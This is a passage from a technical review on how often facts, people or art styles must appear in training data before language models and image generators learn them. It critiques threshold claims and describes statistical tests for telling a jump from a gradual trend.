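Now mix the two, with a share r of facts. A bit spent on facts lowers the total loss by rp. A bit spent on web text lowers it by (1 − r) · αA · m^(−α−1), where m is the number of bits already spent there. The best strategy is to spend every bit where it gains most. All M bits therefore go to web text, and the model stores no facts at all, as long as

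rp/(1 − r) < αA · M^(−α−1)

Once the left side is larger, storing facts is the better use of capacity. The gain per bit does not shrink as the model stores more facts, so all further capacity goes to facts until the model has stored every one. A small increase in the share or in the model's size can therefore raise recall from zero to nearly complete. More training at the same share would not help, because the condition does not depend on the number of exposures.

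When r is small, the left side is close to rp, which is the frequency f of a single fact in the whole mix. The threshold frequency is then proportional to 1/M^(α+1). With α = 0.283, a model ten times as large could learn facts about 19 times as rare.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) derives a related competition between reusable rules and isolated facts, which share one information budget. It studies how the training mixture affects recall in a simplified statistical model rather than in language models.

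### Testing the theory

To test the scaling formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, so some biographies were much more common than others. The biographies had a combined share of 0.01. For each model size, they went down the groups from the most common and took the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80% as the threshold. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the formula predicted an exponent of 1.283. For a model ten times larger, the measured exponent implies a threshold 14 times lower, compared with the predicted 19 times.

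The match is fairly close, but as with the cut-offs in the previous section, reaching a fixed accuracy does not imply that accuracy jumps there. If accuracy rises gradually with frequency f and model size M, as a + b log(f) + c log(M), the frequency needed to reach any given accuracy still follows a power law, proportional to M^(−c/b). The measured exponent therefore supports the theory's account of how model size and frequency trade off, but evidence for a jump has to come from the other experiments.

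The same problem affects the estimates from PopQA. Gu and colleagues ranked its questions by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects and worked down from the most popular. They set the threshold where accuracy on all questions so far fell below 60% for the fifth time. If accuracy followed the log-linear formula used earlier and facts were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000 exposures, this rule would put the threshold at about 10 exposures, where accuracy is 40% and does not jump.

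Across 30 models from several families, the PopQA threshold fell roughly as a power of model size. Gu and colleagues used this trend to estimate undisclosed model sizes. They estimated that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The wide interval means that models of very different sizes can have similar thresholds.

The main experiments also fit the theory less well than the exponent suggests. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits, and a 70M model should be able to store about 140 million. According to the theory, recall should then rise from none of the biographies to all of them as r/(1 − r) grows by about 16%, for example from r = 0.275 to r = 0.305. In the experiment, accuracy was only 58% at r = 0.45. Incomplete training could explain this, since accuracy at r = 0.3 kept improving in longer runs.

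The 410M model's results are harder to reconcile with the theory. If a 70M model starts to learn 320,000 biographies at a share between 0.25 and 0.3, either exponent implies that a 410M model should start to learn 1.28 million at a share between about 0.12 and 0.18. But the 410M model recalled almost nothing at 0.2, even with four times the usual training, or at 0.3 with the usual training. The theory assumes a fully trained model, and perhaps 200 exposures were too few to produce one.

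A similar jump appeared in a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on only one billion tokens, including 10,000 biographies. A model of that size could store about 14 billion bits, while the biographies contain about half a million bits. Capacity was not scarce after so little training, so something else must have caused at least this jump.

The shares in these experiments are also far above those of real knowledge sources. In the pretraining data of OLMo 2, more than 95% of the tokens come from web pages and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. But the theory depends on how often each fact appears, and a fact from Wikipedia may also appear on many other pages. At a share of 0.3, each biography appeared in the 70M model's training data about once per 100 million tokens. If the threshold falls with either exponent, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, like OLMo-2 7B, would need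 about 100 to 300 exposures. If the threshold falls only as slowly as it did between the 70M and 410M models, the model would need more than 1,000. The experiments therefore do not give a reliable minimum number of exposures for models of practical size.

### Exposures without competing text

Models can learn facts from far fewer exposures when the training data contains no web text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models with one million to half a billion parameters only on similar biographies. They measured knowledge in bits by comparing the model's loss on names and details with the loss expected from guessing. Models filled to capacity stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact and about 2 bits after 1,000.

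By this measure, a 70M model can hold all 320,000 biographies after 100 exposures, since they need only about 0.2 bits per parameter. But the 70M model in Gu and colleagues' experiment recalled almost none of them after 3,000 exposures at a share of 0.2.

Even without competing text, recall does not begin at the first exposure. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44M-parameter model on invented biographies and tested it on wordings it had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall, but for a while it learned almost nothing about particular people. This flat period grew nearly in proportion to the number of people. Because each person appears less often in a larger group, recall began after a roughly constant number of exposures per person, so the training count does seem to set a threshold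 in this setting.

During the flat period, the model was learning a general way to look up a person's details by name. To show this, Zucchet and colleagues took a trained model's attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. The new model's training had no flat period. How many exposures a model needs to learn a fact can therefore depend on whether it has already learned to recall other facts of the same kind.

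This also explains why making some people more common than others shortened the flat period. The model could learn the lookup mechanism from the common people and then use it for the rare ones. But it then learned the rare people more slowly because they appeared less often. The best results came from using unequal frequencies early in training and more equal ones later.

Web text could delay a model in learning to look up facts by name, and this delay might also explain part of the jump in Gu and colleagues' experiments. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because they found a similar jump when they continued training a 1B Pythia model that had probably already learned to do this during 100,000 steps on ordinary text. With 2.56 million biographies and a share of 0.2, the model's accuracy was 0.4%. When they kept only half of the biographies, its accuracy over the full set rose to 32.9%.

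### Forgetting between exposures

A model may also fail to learn a rare fact because it forgets the fact between exposures. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested this by resuming the training of OLMo models and inserting 120 passages about invented subjects. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, with the repeats either identical or paraphrased. After every step, the researchers measured the log probability that the models assigned to the correct endings of test sentences about the passages.

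The log probability rose immediately after each exposure, then declined until the next one. The fraction of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the remaining gains were similar. The 7B model gained more from each exposure than the 1B model, but later pretraining checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

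Chang and colleagues extrapolated the declining lines to find when they would reach zero. They suggest that a model cannot learn a fact if the gap between exposures is longer than that interval, however long training lasts. They call this limit the "learnability threshold".

A simplified calculation shows how the spacing between exposures could limit recall. Suppose each exposure adds 1 to the log probability of the correct answer, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. After many exposures, the gain just before the next one levels off at ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 9 if 90% survives, 1 if half survives and 0.11 if 10% survives. If the correct answer needs a gain of 3 to overtake the most probable alternative, the model will learn it only when at least 75% survives each gap.

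The experiment did not test this threshold directly, because it did not vary the gap between exposures. Chang and colleagues estimated the threshold by extending the lines beyond the measurements, and they acknowledge that the actual threshold may differ and is likely to vary between types of facts. They also measured only probabilities and did not check when the model begins to produce the correct answer.

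Varying the batch size, the number of sequences processed in each training step, is another way to test whether forgetting caused the jump in Gu and colleagues' experiments. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the models forgot faster, and the estimated longest gap, measured in tokens, became dozens of times shorter. If forgetting caused the jump, smaller batches should also have made recall worse in Gu and colleagues' experiments. They compared batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences at shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and found similar results. At the two higher shares, smaller batches gave slightly better recall. This counts against forgetting as the main cause of the jump, although their fourfold change in batch size is a weaker test than Chang and colleagues' 16-fold change.

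### Changing how often countries appear

Chan and colleagues studied a task that combines facts with a simple comparison, such as deciding whether France or Brazil is larger. They trained 163M-parameter models for two passes over about one billion tokens of natural text, mixed with varying amounts of text that stated the answers to such comparisons, using three seeds per setting. When the comparison text made up 0.01% or less of the training data, the models did not learn to compare the countries' areas. At 0.1%, they began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and at 1%, within the first 1,000. A model trained at 1% also learned to compare country pairs when a fifth of them were left out of the comparison text, including the omitted pairs, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

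The result is consistent with a threshold between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the rise could also be gradual, since these settings are a factor of ten apart. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share of the training data. The total amount of training stayed the same, so a tenfold larger share also meant ten times as many examples.

A second experiment kept the share at 0.1% and changed how mentions were divided among countries. Besides the usual long-tailed mix, Chan and colleagues built training sets in which all countries appeared about equally often in the natural text, the comparison text or both. The models learned the comparison earliest and best when both texts were even, and worst when both were uneven. Early in training, models tended to choose whichever country they had seen more often. Late in training, they were still more accurate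 when the right answer was the more common country.

In the comparison task, unequal frequencies offer a misleading shortcut, because larger countries tend to get more mentions. This may explain the apparent conflict with the finding by Zucchet and colleagues that unequal frequencies shorten the flat period before recall. The comparison between natural texts is imperfect, because Chan and colleagues had to select different passages to make mentions even, which changed the topics as well as the frequencies.

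In OLMo-2, which trained on natural text without added comparisons, the 32B model began learning to compare areas after about 400 billion tokens and the 13B model after about one trillion. The 1B and 7B models had not learned to do so after about four trillion. A minimum model size is consistent with the capacity theory, but it could also arise if larger models learn more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues observed.

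### Count, share or spacing

When training data are well shuffled, a fact's share of the data almost entirely determines the average spacing between its mentions. If each mention takes up L tokens and the fact has a share f of the data, the average gap between mentions is L/f tokens, so halving the share doubles the gap. The experiments by Gu and colleagues show that frequency per token matters in addition to the total count, but they do not show whether competition for capacity or forgetting is responsible, because changing the share also changes the spacing. A direct test would keep the count and share fixed and vary only the spacing, for example by concentrating each biography's exposures in one part of the training run.

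Allen-Zhu and Li provide the most useful comparison because they changed the rest of the data while keeping the count and share of the useful biographies fixed. These biographies made up one eighth of the training tokens, and training ran eight times as long so that each biography still had 100 exposures. The table shows how the other seven eighths affected how much useful knowledge the model stored, compared with 100 exposures and no other text.

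| Other text | Exposures of useful biographies | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, repeated very often | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million people, each seen rarely | 100 | 20 times less |
| 100 million people, each seen rarely | 300 | 3 times less |
| 100 million people, each seen rarely | 1,000 | 1.3 times less |
| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 100 | 2 times less |
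| 100 million people, with useful text marked | 300 | Unchanged |

The first two rows have the same count, share and average spacing, so none of these variables can explain why the model in one row stores 20 times as much useful knowledge as the model in the other. The capacity theory doesn't fully explain it either. If there are 200,000 useful biographies, each one appears about 70 times as often as each non-useful biography, so a model with limited capacity should store the useful ones first.

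The last two rows suggest that the model has trouble identifying which people are worth remembering. When most names appear only once or twice, learning the general distribution of birthplaces and employers reduces the loss more reliably than learning about any one person. A special token at the start of each useful biography distinguishes the two kinds of text and removes most of the problem. More exposures also help a great deal here, unlike in the 70M model at a share of 0.2. This may be because web text contains many patterns that the model can keep learning, while biographies of people it rarely sees contain few.

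In other settings, the number of examples explains the results better than their share of the data. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private information, trained small models on 20 rare examples, either alone or as 1% to 16.7% of a larger mix. On four measures of memorisation, the results with and without the other data were indistinguishable. A fifth measure, a probability ratio, was much higher in the mixtures, especially at the lowest share, but those models also trained for more passes over the data. Twenty examples take up very little of a model's capacity, so competition with other data should matter less.

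A threshold in total dataset size can also reflect the number of examples of a single item. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) studies mixtures of real text and text written by language models, which tends to leave out rare knowledge. It predicts that the k-th most common item is learned once the dataset reaches a size of k^β/π, where π is the share of real text. If an item's frequency in real text falls as k^(−β), this is the size at which the expected number of real examples reaches about one. Collecting more data of the same kind would eventually pass this threshold, but not the one in the capacity theory.

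When facts are mixed into ordinary web text, the best single predictor of the jump is each fact's share of the training data, rather than the whole collection's share. The number of exposures matters more once a fact is common enough for the model to start learning it, or when little else competes with it. Forgetting between exposures probably contributes, but the batch-size results make it less likely to be the main cause. The threshold share also depends on the size of the model and the rest of the data, so a threshold measured with 70M models and invented biographies cannot simply be applied to another training run. No direct replication of Gu and colleagues' main experiment seems to have appeared by the end of 2026.

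## How many images a generator needs to reproduce a person or a style

Many text-to-image generators, which learn from captioned pictures, can draw a well-known person or imitate a painter when a prompt gives the name. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimate that a model needs 200 to 700 training images of a person or an artist's style before it can do this, and they call that number the imitation threshold. The threshold is of legal as well as scientific interest because artists have sued the makers of such models for copying their styles.

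The direct way to find how many images a generator needs would be to train a series of generators with different numbers of images of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $10 million for a person with 100,000 images. They instead compared different people, and different artists, within existing generators. Their data are therefore observational, like the plots of diagnosis codes.

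### From captions to a threshold

The study covers four sets of about 400 names each: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. To count the training images for a name, Verma and colleagues searched the captions and retrieved up to 100,000 matching images. Only about 60% of these showed the person or the style, so a classifier removed the rest. For faces, the classifier compared each image with up to ten photographs verified to show that person.

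Each generator then produced 1,000 images per name, 200 from each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". A recognition model for faces or art styles converted each image into a list of numbers. The imitation score is the average similarity between the generated images and the ten training images most like them. With Stable Diffusion 1.1, scores ran from about 0 to 0.5 for faces and from about 0.2 to 0.76 for art styles. Verma and colleagues sorted the names by training count, ran a change-point algorithm on the scores and took the first change point as the threshold.

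| Generator | Training set | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | LAION2B-en | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION2B-en | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | LAION-5B | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

The two generators with the same training data have similar thresholds. LDM, an earlier model, has the highest threshold in every column and the smallest training set, with 400 million images compared with 2.3 billion for Stable Diffusion 1.1. If a person's share of the data determined the threshold, LDM should need fewer images, because each image is a larger share of a smaller set. But the models also differ in other ways.

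Verma and colleagues attribute the higher thresholds of version 2.1 to its text encoder, the part that processes the prompt. As evidence, they report that versions 1.1 to 1.5, which share an encoder, have thresholds of 234 to 252 for politicians, compared with 369 for version 2.1. Each of these figures is a single estimate from all the politicians, whereas the table gives averages over many subsets. The comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect, because version 2.1 also had different training data.

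### How change-point detection works

A change-point algorithm cuts an ordered series into segments and treats the scores in each segment as one flat level plus noise. It needs a cost function, which measures how badly the flat levels fit. A common choice is the sum of squared distances between the scores and the mean of their segment. Extra cuts can always reduce this cost, so the algorithm also charges a penalty β for each one and minimises

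total cost of all segments + β × number of change points

This study uses the PELT algorithm ("pruned exact linear time"). It works through the series from the left and records the lowest total up to each position. To save time, it drops earlier positions that can no longer be the last cut in the best solution. "Exact" means that PELT finds the true minimum of the formula, not that the data contain a jump.

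Suppose eight artists, sorted by training count, have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, up to 0.8. The squared error around their mean of 0.45 is 0.42. Splitting the series in half, with means of 0.25 and 0.65, reduces the error to 0.10. With a penalty of 0.1, PELT would therefore place a change point after the fourth artist, even though the scores rise in a straight line.

The penalty also affects where the first change point falls. With a penalty of 0.02, the best solution for the same eight scores has three cuts, the first after the second artist. If the first change point were taken as the threshold, lowering the penalty would by itself lower the threshold.

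PELT takes the scores in order of training count but ignores how far apart the counts are, so the threshold it finds also depends on which artists the researchers include. The published plot for classical styles gives the count for each of 418 artists, and 210 of them have at most 304 images. The estimated threshold of 304 is almost exactly the median of the sample, which is where PELT would make a single cut in a steadily rising series. This tendency can't explain every estimate, because the threshold for celebrities is about 36% of the way along its list.

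Verma and colleagues say their results support the assumption of a large jump. But when they ran PELT on the full sets for the three versions of Stable Diffusion, it found a second change point in nine of twelve cases, sometimes at several thousand images. Scores therefore often kept rising well after the number of images passed the supposed threshold. PELT also fits a series of flat levels to a gradual rise, so the change points it finds don't establish that scores jump.

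### What the standard errors measure

The published thresholds have standard errors of only 1 to 5 images. Verma and colleagues calculated these errors by drawing 1,000 subsets of the names, estimating a threshold for each subset and taking the standard error of the mean. The standard error measures how precisely they know the average over subsets. It shrinks as they draw more subsets, even without new data, and would be a tenth as large with 100,000 subsets.

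The spread between subsets is a better guide to the uncertainty. For celebrities and Stable Diffusion 1.1, the paper's text gives 399 ± 85 images, and dividing 85 by the square root of 1,000 gives the standard error of 3 in the results table. Two standard deviations either side of 399 covers about 230 to 570 images. This range still doesn't account for errors that affect all subsets alike, such as miscounted images or an unsuitable penalty.

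| Set (Stable Diffusion 1.1) | Change points, all names | Mean over subsets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 364 | 399 | 85 |
| Politicians | 234 | 284 | 87 |
| Classical styles | 112 and 391 | 304 | 56 |
| Modern styles | 198 | 208 | 26 |

For classical styles, the first change point in the full set is 112, more than three standard deviations below the mean over subsets, possibly because smaller samples often support only one change point, which then falls between the full set's two. An earlier version of the study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), used the full-set estimates as its main results. It concluded that models cannot imitate anything with fewer than 200 training images, although its estimates for classical styles were 112 and 185.

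Verma and colleagues suggest that generators need fewer images to reproduce a politician than a celebrity because about twice as many of the politicians' pictures show one person alone. With Stable Diffusion 1.1, however, the difference of 115 images is smaller than its standard deviation of about 122, so it could be due to chance. The other generators show a difference in the same direction, but they were tested on the same people, so their results are not independent evidence.

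### Three assumptions and their checks

The method assumes that names with equal training counts would have equal scores. To check this, Verma and colleagues took pairs of names whose counts differed by fewer than ten images and averaged the differences in score. The averages were between −0.009 and 0.002. But positive and negative differences cancel out, so the average would be zero even if half the pairs differed by 0.3 and the other half by −0.3. Most of the celebrity pairs also seem to involve people with ten images or fewer, whose scores are nearly all close to zero anyway.

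Even if this assumption held on average, the threshold would describe a domain such as art styles rather than any one artist, as Verma and colleagues state. A painter with 150 images could still be easy to imitate, and one with 1,000 could be hard. Lawsuits normally concern particular artists, so the threshold is of limited use as evidence in them.

The second assumption is that nothing else connected with training count affects the score. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten politicians who became well known after its training data were collected. For each politician, they mixed 50 to 800 images of that person with random pictures to make a set of 10,000. The table shows six of the eleven image counts they tried.

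| Images of the politician | 50 | 100 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

In the original model, politicians above the estimated threshold of 234 images had an average score of 0.26. The fine-tuned models reached that score at 250 images, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the estimate is accurate. But the scores pass 0.26 without any visible jump. Across all eleven image counts, they rise by about 0.07 each time the number of images doubles. A straight line against the logarithm of the count explains 98% of their variance, compared with 75% for the best fit with a single jump. That jump falls between 200 and 250 images, so a method that looks for flat levels separated by a jump would put a threshold there too. Averaging over ten politicians could hide sharper jumps for individuals, but the published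 averages support a log-linear trend.

The agreement between 234 and 250 may also be a coincidence. The 250 images made up 2.5% of the fine-tuning data, whereas 234 images are about 0.00001% of LAION2B-en. The experiment also does not test whether photographs of famous people in the original data are clearer or better captioned than those of obscure people.

The third assumption is that every image of a person teaches the model equally much. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned on 20 random samples of 400 images for each of five politicians, and the scores had standard deviations of only 0.02 to 0.03. This is weak support for the assumption, because large random samples from one pool contain similar mixtures of useful and useless pictures. The study's own exceptions count against it. For example, Cacee Cobb appears in 706 images but alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly. The 2024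 version of the paper also states that close-ups of one person seem to teach the model more than crowded pictures do.

Other exceptions come from miscounting. The actor Thandiwe Newton had 172 images under that name but a score of 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. A search for the spelling "Thandie" found another 12,177 images. Aliases explain most of the celebrities who scored high with few recorded images, but correcting only the names that contradict a threshold makes the threshold look sharper than it is. A fair correction would require searching for aliases of every name.

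Human ratings support the imitation score. Fifteen people rated generated images of 40 celebrities on a five-point scale, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the scores. For 20 art styles, the correlation with one expert's ratings was 0.91. The evidence for the threshold is weaker. If a rating of 3 or more counts as successful imitation, the threshold correctly classified 33 of the 40 celebrities and 19 of the 20 styles. But half of the names came from each side of the threshold, and many were probably far from it, so other cut-offs might have done as well. As with the cut-offs for facts in different languages, a threshold can be useful even if performance improves gradually rather than jumping at that point.

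### Log-linear gains in image–text models

Udandarao and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2024. They compared how well 34 models performed on 4,029 concepts, including objects, animals, activities and scenes, with how often each concept appeared in the training data. Ten models were versions of CLIP, which can classify a picture by choosing the class name that matches it best, and the other 24 were image generators. In both groups, average scores rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of appearances.

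The table shows average classification accuracy, in percent, for four of the CLIP models. The number in each training set's name is its approximate size in millions of image–caption pairs.

| Training set and model | Count 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, RN50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B-16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
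| YFCC-15M, ViT-B-16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L-14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

The trend is not perfectly log-linear. In nine of the ten CLIP models, accuracy rose more between the 10–100 and 100–1,000 bands than between the two bands before them. But the models don't switch from failure to success at any one band. The last model was right 60% of the time on concepts with a count of zero, so the search probably missed many of their images, or the model could recognise them from related concepts.

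Udandarao and colleagues tested two other explanations for the trend. It persisted when they used a model trained without the 50 million pictures most similar to the test images, and when they used a training set of entirely synthetic images and captions. These checks make it less likely that near-copies of test images produced the trend, but they don't control for differences in difficulty between rare and common concepts.

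The evidence on generators is weaker. The main measure was an automatic score for how attractive a picture looks, which can be high even if the picture shows the wrong subject. The trend was also less pronounced, which Udandarao and colleagues attribute to the tested concepts appearing often in the training data. Because existing human ratings gave inconsistent results, they asked six volunteers to judge whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 had produced accurate portraits of 360 public figures, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no". Average accuracy again rose log-linearly with the number of captions containing the person's name.

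### How both findings can arise

That study of portraits is the closest comparison with the imitation thresholds, because Verma and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on people and found a threshold of 234 images for politicians. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies analyzed their data. Udandarao and colleagues averaged scores within bands of similar counts, which can make many sharp thresholds at different counts look like a smooth line. Verma and colleagues used an algorithm that fits flat levels to any series, so it can produce a threshold even when the underlying trend is smooth.

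That threshold then depends partly on the range of image counts. Suppose scores rise log-linearly and the names are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 images. If PELT makes one cut, it will be at about 316 images, well within the published range. If the names run from 100 to 100,000 images instead, the cut for the same generator moves to about 3,160.

The metrics also differ in how they respond to small numbers of images. A face-recognition score stays near zero until the generated face starts to resemble the right person, so it can have a floor at low counts. The scores of 0.01 and 0.04 for celebrities with about 170 images suggest that it does. Classification accuracy can improve earlier, because a model that has learned only that a warbler is a small bird can already rule out aircraft and flowers. A floor followed by a gradual rise would fit much of the evidence from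 both studies, but only a direct comparison of the curves could show that it fits better than a step or a straight line.

Later work has extended the findings on frequency but has not settled the shape of the curve. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on pictures that combine objects it had never seen together in training, and finds that the frequencies of the separate objects predict how well it does. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) is a more controlled study of generators that uses 31 million image–text pairs with 20,000 noun concepts and varies model size, the amount of data and the balance between common and rare concepts. It measures whether a generator can combine concepts correctly, not how many images it needs to learn one.

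When a developer filters the training images, a count from the raw collection overstates how many images of a person the model saw. *LACON* (2026) attributes poor pictures of rare concepts partly to quality filters that discard useful training images. It instead trains on the unfiltered collection and gives the model information about each picture's quality. Verma and colleagues caution that their thresholds may not carry over to larger models or larger training sets. The thresholds also do not apply when a user fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of one person.

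## How to test for a threshold against a gradual trend

Averaging scores within bands can hide thresholds, and an algorithm that fits flat levels can produce false ones when accuracy rises steadily. Researchers can avoid both problems by fitting smooth and abrupt curves to the same unbinned per-class scores and comparing how well each curve predicts them.

### Fitting the curves

Recall is again the easiest score to model. For a class with training count n and test count m, let h be the number of test cases that the model found. Write x for log10(n) and μ for the expected recall at that count. Three of the shapes described earlier and a two-segment line cover the main claims:

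- **Line in log count:** μ = a + b·x
- **Saturating power law:** μ = c − a·n^(−b)
- **Two-segment line:** μ = a + b₁·min(x − γ, 0) + b₂·max(x − γ, 0)
- **Step:** μ = a for x < γ, and μ = a + δ for x ≥ γ

Here γ is the location of the break on the logarithmic scale. The two-segment line changes slope from b₁ to b₂ at γ without a jump, so it describes a rise followed by a plateau if b₂ is zero.

If classes with the same training count were equally difficult, h would follow a binomial distribution. The best-fitting constants would then maximise the log-likelihood, summed over classes:

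log L = Σ [h·log μ + (m − h)·log(1 − μ)]

Each test case adds one term, so a class with three test cases has little influence. But real classes differ in difficulty, and the binomial formula then gives common classes far too much weight. The beta-binomial distribution instead lets each class have its own true recall, which varies around μ with variance ρμ(1 − μ). The variance of measured recall becomes

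μ(1 − μ)/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose true recall across classes has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which gives ρ = 0.107. With the binomial formula, a class with 1,000 test cases gets 100 times as much weight as one with 10. With the beta-binomial, it gets only 1.8 times as much, because even a perfectly measured class is only one sample of how recall varies between classes.

F1 does not fit this scheme because it is not a share of a fixed number of cases. Researchers can instead model recall and precision separately, using the number of predictions of the rare class as the denominator for precision.

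### Comparing the fits

Extra constants make a curve more flexible, so it can fit noise. Two common criteria add a penalty for this, and the curve with the lowest total wins:

AIC = −2 log L + 2q

BIC = −2 log L + q·ln(N)

Here q is the number of constants and N is the number of classes. AIC (the Akaike information criterion) is designed to select the fitted curve that diverges least from the truth. BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) is designed to select the true curve if it is among the candidates.

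A step needs a larger AIC penalty than the usual 2 per constant. Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025), in *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, show that the location of a jump should add 6 to the penalty, while the location of a bend still adds 2. Counting ρ as well, the penalties are 6 for the line, 8 for the power law, 10 for the two-segment line and 12 for the step. When Nakajima and Ninomiya reanalysed British COVID-19 case numbers and allowed bends as well as jumps, some of the jumps in an earlier analysis no longer seemed necessary.

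AICc, a version of AIC corrected for small samples, adds 2q(q + 1)/(N − q − 1) to AIC. A two-segment line has four constants (q = 4), so with five frequency bands (N = 5) the denominator is zero. Five band averages are therefore too few to compare a two-segment line with any other model using AICc.

Held-out likelihood needs no penalty. The researcher fits each curve to, say, 90% of the classes, calculates log L for the other 10%, and repeats this until every class has been held out. Holding out whole classes is important because if some of a class's test cases remain in the fitting data, a curve can score well by following that class's own difficulty.

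A small difference in fit should be treated as inconclusive. *The Ignition Index* (2026) compares a line, an S-shaped curve and a step for accuracies measured at successive layers of language models. It treats the data as consistent with both a gradual and an abrupt change unless the step's AICc is lower by at least 4. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) uses a stricter rule, choosing a power law over a line only when the difference exceeds 10 at three successive measurements.

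### Why an ordinary significance test fails

A significance test for a break starts from the hypothesis that there is none. Under that hypothesis, b₁ equals b₂, or δ is zero, and γ drops out of the formula, so the location of the break has no true value and every location fits equally well. Standard tests assume that every parameter has a true value under the hypothesis being tested, so their p-values are wrong here. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, point out that the classical optimality results for the likelihood-ratio, Wald and Lagrange multiplier tests do not apply either.

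Fitting a threshold favors the location where chance has produced the largest difference. Suppose true recall is the same for every class in a long list sorted by training count. If a researcher tries every split in the middle 70% of the list and keeps the one with the largest difference in recall, an ordinary 5% test will falsely detect a step about 40% of the time.

### Tests that allow for the search

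The statistician R. B. Davies proposed a correction that needs no simulation. It calculates an ordinary test statistic for a change in slope at each of several candidate locations and takes the largest absolute value, M. If V is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring statistics, then

p ≤ 2 × [Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)]

With M = 2.5 and V = 3, the corrected p-value is 0.065, compared with 0.012 for a location fixed in advance. The correction grows with V because a statistic that varies more between locations is more likely to be large at one of them by chance. The bound works better for bends than for jumps, because the statistic for a jump changes erratically from one location to the next, so V keeps growing as the researcher adds locations.

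*Package {segmented}* (Muggeo, 2026) describes free R software for this test. The software uses ten equally spaced locations by default, so the user should supply log counts instead of raw counts. It also handles binomial data, but by default it assumes that classes do not differ in difficulty. With ρ = 0.107 and 100 test cases per class, the true variance is 11.6 times the binomial variance, so the test statistics would be about 3.4 times too large and almost any plot would appear to have a break.

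Bruce Hansen's method uses simulation instead. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, compares a straight line with a two-segment line through the statistic

F = N·(s₀² − s₁²)/s₁²

where s₀² and s₁² are the mean squared errors of the line and the two-segment line. The test has four steps:

1. Fit the straight line and keep the residuals, the differences between the data and the line.
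2. Multiply each residual by a random number from the standard normal distribution. This produces artificial data without a break.
3. Fit both curves to the artificial data, searching for the best location again, and calculate F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of simulated F values at least as large as the real one.

Hansen applied the test to the claim that economic growth slows when government debt passes a certain level. In 218 years of US data, the best-fitting bend was at a debt of 43.8% of GDP, with F = 5.66. The p-value would have been about 0.02 if that location had been known in advance, but the simulation gave 0.15. Hansen calls the result inconclusive because the test had only modest power to detect a bend of the estimated size. An earlier paper, *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis* (Hansen, 1996), found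 that sampling variation could explain a threshold that another economist had reported in US growth rates.

A parametric bootstrap adapts this idea to per-class recall. The researcher fits a smooth curve with the beta-binomial formula, then simulates many datasets by drawing a new h for every class from the fitted distribution while keeping each n and m the same. Fitting both the smooth curve and the step to each dataset shows how much better the step can fit by chance when the true trend is smooth. The simulated recalls spread out at low counts as the real ones do, so the researcher won't mistake that spread for a threshold.

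If the true curve saturates, a step may fit better than a straight line even when there is no threshold, so the simulation should start from the smooth curve that fits best. The researcher should also simulate from the step and check whether the smooth curve's advantage, if it has one, could be due to chance. If neither simulation rules out the curve it started from, the researcher cannot tell from the data which one is right.

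### An interval for the location

A claimed threshold needs a confidence interval for its location as well as a p-value. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, works badly here. In Hansen's simulations, 90% confidence intervals of this kind contained the true location only 67% to 75% of the time.

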